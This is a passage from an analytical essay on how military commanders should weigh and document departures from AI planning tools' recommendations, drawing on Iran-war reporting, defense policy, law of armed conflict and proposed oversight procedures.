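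Srivatsan does not show that the tools marked alternative scenarios "Low Confidence" and relegated them to annexes, though the article states this as fact. Its endnotes list news reports, commentary and general research, and none of the titles suggests a record of what the tools produced. Srivatsan also writes that AI suggested about 42 targets an hour, too many for people to review properly. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is also about 42 an hour, so the figure may be the rate of strikes. That rate would not show how long anyone spent on each target, especially since analysts had chosen many of them years earlier.

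There is much better evidence that the warning reached Trump, whatever the AI tools ranked first. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him in several briefings that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz with mines, drones and missiles, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima. Trump acknowledged the risk but told his team that Iran would probably give in first, and that the military could handle a closure. Ynetnews reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, gave a similar warning. Years of Pentagon war games had also predicted a closure, according to *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

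A weaker version of Srivatsan's claim could still be true. CNN's *Trump administration underestimated Iran war's impact on Strait of Hormuz* cites sources who said the Pentagon and the National Security Council had significantly underestimated Iran's willingness to act. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Pentagon planners expected Iran to mine the Strait of Hormuz, which would also have stopped Iran's own oil exports. Iran instead relied mainly on missiles and drones, and ships carrying its oil kept sailing for weeks. The White House maintains that it had prepared for anything Iran might do.

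Software may have contributed to these misjudgements, but human reasoning can explain them. In June 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called closing the strait "economic suicide" for Iran. Iran also left the strait open after American air strikes that month. People could easily conclude that it would do so again, although the 2026 attack killed Iran's supreme leader and threatened the government's survival. The president also planned the war with a small group of advisers, which left fewer people to question the assumption.

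To test Srivatsan's account, investigators would need the scenarios the tools generated before the war, their rankings and the briefings staff prepared from them. If closure ranked low and planners who used the tools prepared less for it than planners who didn't, the loop may have operated inside the headquarters even though the president heard the warning elsewhere.

### Which departures can anyone check?

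Trump rejected warnings from people, and there is no public evidence that he followed or overruled a computed plan. His decision therefore provides little evidence about departures from such plans. It does show that events can test a forecast more directly than they can test a plan. If advisers had put the chance of a closure at 80% and a tool had put it at 10%, the advisers would have given the closure eight times the probability that the tool did. One event can't establish which of them forecasts better in general, but a few dozen such comparisons would begin to.

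An officer's factual corrections are even easier to check. When a tool at Fort Polk invented a control measure, anyone could confirm that the officer was right to reject it by comparing the tool's draft with the division's order. Nobody can make a similar comparison for US Forces Japan, because nobody will see how the headquarters would have performed over the same years if it had been organised around a single role. The practical evidence for overruling software is therefore strongest on facts that a staff can look up, and very limited on the choice between whole plans.

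The published cases may also make departing from a tool's plan look wiser than it is, because a staff can report a mistake it catches but will probably never find out that it rejected a computed plan better than its own.

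## Who decides on a departure, and who answers for it?

An officer who corrects a wrong unit name in a tool's draft takes no risk, because anyone can look the name up. Rejecting a whole plan is risky for a commander, because if the attack fails, an inquiry may follow, and the investigators will have the tool's advice in front of them.

### Why a commander may follow a plan that looks wrong

Suppose the tool ranks the ford plan first, the commander orders the bridge plan, and the attack fails. The record shows that the commander turned down the plan with the better odds, and nobody can prove that the ford attack would have failed too. If the commander follows the tool and fails, the record usually shows no better plan that was turned down, and the commander can say that the staff used the approved system and was unlucky.

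Srivatsan observes that commanders have to justify themselves when they depart from a tool's output but not when they agree with it, and fears that "The machine recommended it" will become an implicit defence. Salinas and Gioe, writing for Modern War Institute, expect that commanders will feel the system has validated their decisions and so stop thinking of those decisions as their own.

This pressure can be strong enough to make a commander choose the worse plan. Suppose a commander thinks the tool's plan has a 60% chance of success and the alternative has 70%. Failure does 1 unit of damage to the commander's career if they followed the tool and 3 units if they departed from it. The expected damage is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 units for following and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 units for departing. Departing therefore adds 0.5 units of expected damage and raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which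 is worthwhile for the commander only if they value success at more than 5 units. A commander who values it at 2 units would depart only for a plan with a chance above 76%. If both kinds of failure did the same damage, the commander would have no reason to choose the worse plan.

No one has measured this effect among commanders. The closest evidence is Albright's study of judges, who seemed to follow lenient advice because it lowered their personal risk. People can also be blamed for following a tool. After the Minab strike, Bloomberg's sources faulted staff for trusting Maven too much. The size of the asymmetry probably depends on how an army runs its inquiries and promotions, both of which it can change.

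Staffs can avoid blame in a similar way. Denzel warns that a plan giving every objective equal weight offers "plausible deniability", because nobody has visibly chosen which objective to sacrifice. If the plan fails, there is no particular decision to criticise.

### What policy and law ask of the commander

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires commanders who authorise such weapons to use appropriate care and to obey the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, as Garamone (2023) explains in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it doesn't cover software that ranks courses of action for commanders. The directive therefore offers no guidance on when a commander should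 depart from the software's ranking.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The memorandum states that commanders "shall remain responsible and accountable", but in a sentence about civil liberties and privacy, not battle plans. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the new version should cover software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That definition would still exclude a tool whose plans need a commander's approval. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one accountable person for each engagement in which AI recommends targets or lethal force.

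NATO's principles for the use of AI require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. Britain's wording is "context-appropriate human involvement". These phrases make a person answerable but don't specify how that person should weigh a tool's advice.

A signature may not amount to control either, as witnesses told Congress in September (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A congressional watchdog also found that the Pentagon's AI projects don't always follow its guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

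The law of armed conflict is more specific, but it mainly concerns harm to civilians. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts that customary law requires it to distinguish civilians from military targets and to avoid excessive harm. Commanders can also be criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish them.

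These duties fall on people, and a tool's recommendation is only information. It doesn't excuse a commander who skipped a feasible check, and rejecting it isn't an offence. If the ford and bridge plans are both lawful, the commander may choose either, even if the brigade would suffer thirty more casualties under one of them.

Courts judge commanders by what they could have known at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully laying waste to northern Norway but convicted him of other crimes. He had feared a Soviet pursuit that did not come, and the judges accepted that he had honestly believed the danger was urgent. Planning software makes this test easier to apply and perhaps harsher, because a court may find in its logs an available warning that nobody read.

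### Five proposals and three kinds of mistake

Several writers have proposed ways to help a headquarters decide when to trust a tool:

- Salinas and Gioe want tools to show confidence ranges, assumptions and gaps in their data. Officers would learn when and how to disagree with a tool, and promotion boards would stop punishing departures as such.
- Denzel wants staffs to present several coherent plans, each with an account of where it breaks down.
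- Srivatsan wants staffs to have AI argue against whatever plan the commander prefers. The commander would also state in advance what observations would disprove the plan's main assumptions. An independent officer would certify that the commander had considered the objections.
- White wants commanders to set, before fighting begins, how confident a system must be to act and when it must stop.
- Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, want commanders to limit each tool to certain times, places and tasks, and to be able to withdraw it. Operators would have to qualify, units would be recertified regularly, and a safety officer would record incidents.

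The ford plan could be wrong because the river forecast is unreliable, because the tool has no information that the division wants to use the bridge road afterwards, or because a database wrongly lists a minefield near the ford as cleared. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each proposal would deal with these problems.

| Proposal | Shaky forecast | Missing aim | Wrong record | Good departures | Time |
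|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show uncertainty and teach disagreement | Probably catches it | Only if an officer raises it | Only if the tool shows the record's age | Easier | Training, then minutes |
| Several plans with breaking points | Sometimes | Probably catches it | Misses it if every plan uses the record | Easier | Perhaps an hour or more |
| Argue against the preferred plan | Probably catches it | Sometimes | Only if someone checks the minefield | Harder if any objection counts | Perhaps an hour |
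| Thresholds and stops | Only if the confidence score is accurate | Misses it | Misses it | Hardest once action starts | Mostly beforehand |
| Limits on use | Avoids it if forecasts are off limits | Misses it in permitted tasks | Misses it in permitted tasks | Little effect | Weeks, beforehand |

None of the proposals reliably catches a false record that looks certain. Someone has to catch it by checking the record against what is actually there, as analysts could have done at Minab.

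### Catching bad plans without blocking good departures

Confidence ranges are useful, but officers can misread them. Suppose the tool gives the ford plan a 68% chance of success and the bridge plan 64%, each with a 95% range of plus or minus 8 points. Because the ranges overlap, a commander might treat the plans as equal. But if the errors are independent and the commander knows nothing else, there is about a 76% chance that the ford plan is better. The commander therefore needs a reason to prefer the bridge, and officers who learn to disagree with tools should also learn that overlapping ranges do not make two plans equal.

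The wording of a prediction also matters. Probasco and colleagues compare a display showing a 90% chance of an uprising with one showing that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same three warning signs. The second invites an officer to ask how many cases there were and whether this one is similar.

Denzel's procedure exposes choices between aims that the other procedures often miss. It also guards against a habit Denzel has seen in staffs of acknowledging that judgement can't be automated but then treating the tool's recommendation as a decision. The procedure shows where each plan fails, which others can then check. But if all four plans are built on the same false record, they will still look like independent options.

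Srivatsan's procedure has the advantage of challenging commanders equally whether they agree with the tool or depart from it. But a language model can argue against almost anything. Suppose it can write a convincing case against 90% of bad plans and 80% of good ones, and 30% of plans are bad. A convincing case then raises the chance that a plan is bad from 30% to only about 33%. If officers had to drop every plan that attracted a convincing objection, they would lose most of the good ones. They should look for objections they can check, such as a claim that the trucks will run out of fuel. The conditions for disproof are useful for the same reason, provided someone can observe them in time to change the plan.

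White's thresholds suit decisions that a machine must make in seconds. If acting on a false prediction does harm F and failing to act on a true one does harm L, a system should act only when its probability of being right exceeds F / (F + L). For a ship under missile attack, a wasted interceptor might count as 5 units of harm and a hit as 100, so the ship should fire when the probability that a threat is real exceeds about 5%. In a tense crisis, a mistaken strike might count as 1,900 units and a delay as 100, which raises the threshold to 95%. This agrees with White's advice to demand near-certainty in a murky crisis and accept less in fast defensive action.

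The formula assumes that the confidence score is accurate. KataGo often put its chance of winning above 99% until just before it lost, so a confidence threshold would not have stopped it. A reader of White's article commented that the score reflects data and assumptions from months or years before the battle. Automatic action also leaves commanders no time for a departure, so they must act on any disagreement beforehand, when they set the limits.

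Limits on where a headquarters may use a tool reduce the number of bad recommendations but also exclude some good ones. Probasco and colleagues would scrutinise predictions of human behaviour most closely, so a brigade might let its tool calculate march times but not predict when the defenders will retreat. If the tool later proved good at predicting retreats, the brigade would have to relax the limit to benefit.

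A check can be worth the time it takes, even in a hurry. If an hour less rehearsal lowers the brigade's chance of success by 1.5 percentage points, and replacing a bad plan raises it by 20, an hour-long check is worthwhile if it catches a bad plan more than 7.5% of the time. A headquarters with only twenty minutes to decide may do best to ask just Srivatsan's question: if the AI is wrong, what evidence would show it?

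### What headquarters have tried

Only Denzel describes using the proposed procedure in real planning, at US Forces Japan. No other staff worked on the same problem without the procedure, so nobody knows whether it improved the decision. The brigade at Fort Polk did something close to Srivatsan's procedure when it had AI generate awkward questions about its plan, but the captains did not measure how many faults the questions exposed. Srivatsan proposes a six-month pilot in one joint command but gives no result. Salinas and Gioe report no trial of their proposals, and neither does White.

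Probasco and colleagues cite a training programme at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as an early example of certifying users, but give no figures on whether its graduates make fewer mistakes. They also cite reporting from Gaza that Israeli forces used the targeting systems Lavender and Gospel with extensive oversight before October 2023, but that the policy changed afterwards. A source said, "We didn't go through them one by one". Commanders are most tempted to drop a slow check when they have the most targets, which is also when a high error rate does the most harm. An army could make checks harder to drop by deciding in peacetime who may relax a limit, and by requiring that person to sign for the decision.

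### A record of one departure

A short record, written before the attack, would let others fairly judge a commander's decision to depart from the tool's plan. In an invented example, a brigade is due to attack at 04:00, and its commander rejects the plan six hours earlier.

| Entry | What the commander records at 22:00 |
|---|---|
| Decision | The bridge plan instead of the ford plan |
| Tool's advice | Ford 68%, bridge 64%, assuming an 80% chance that vehicles can ford the river |
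| Point where the ranking changes | A chance of about 73% |
| Fact the tool lacked | At 21:30 two patrols separately found the ford 30 cm deeper than at noon, and still rising |
| Why the staff could not enter it | The tool takes river data only from a forecasting service that next updates at 06:00 |
| Commander's estimate | A 60% chance that vehicles can ford the river, which gives the ford plan 56% and the bridge plan 63% |
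| Disagreement | The engineer officer estimates 70%, which still slightly favours the bridge |
| What would reverse the decision | A reading at 23:30 that shows the river back at its noon depth |

The record should include the tool's data and numbers but should not rely on the tool's written explanation. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which invented justifications made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

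A reviewer can check most of this without knowing who won. The reviewer can ask whether the patrols reported those depths, whether the forecast had already included the rain, whether 60% was a reasonable estimate, and whether the bridge plan follows from it. The reviewer can also ask whether anyone took the 23:30 reading and whether the commander acted on it.

The result of the battle would add almost no evidence about whether the departure was wise, because defeat is about equally likely either way. If the commander is right that the chance of fording is 60%, the bridge attack will fail 37% of the time. If the tool's estimate of 80% is right, the attack will fail 36% of the time.

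The river is more informative, because scouts can measure it at 04:00 whichever crossing the brigade uses. The army can then score each forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if vehicles could have crossed and 0 if not, so that a lower score is better. The commander's forecast of 60% scores 0.36 if the ford is impassable and 0.16 if it is passable, while the tool's forecast of 80% scores 0.64 and 0.04. One night proves little, since a 60% forecast allows for either result. If the commander's 60% were correct in many similar cases, the average scores would be 0.24 for the commander and 0.28 for the tool. Confirming that difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 190 cases, so an army would have to pool records from many headquarters.

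Some departures rest on an aim rather than a fact. If the commander chose the bridge because the division wanted to send another brigade up that road, river readings would be irrelevant. The reviewer would ask whether the division did want this and whether it thought the extra casualties were worth accepting. The commander could settle both questions by messaging the division before the attack and attaching the reply.

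Commanders who follow the tool should fill in the same form as those who depart from it. If the form were required only for departures, a tired commander would have one more reason to conform. After a failed attack at the ford, investigators could also use the form to see whether the commander had known about the rising water and ordered the crossing anyway.
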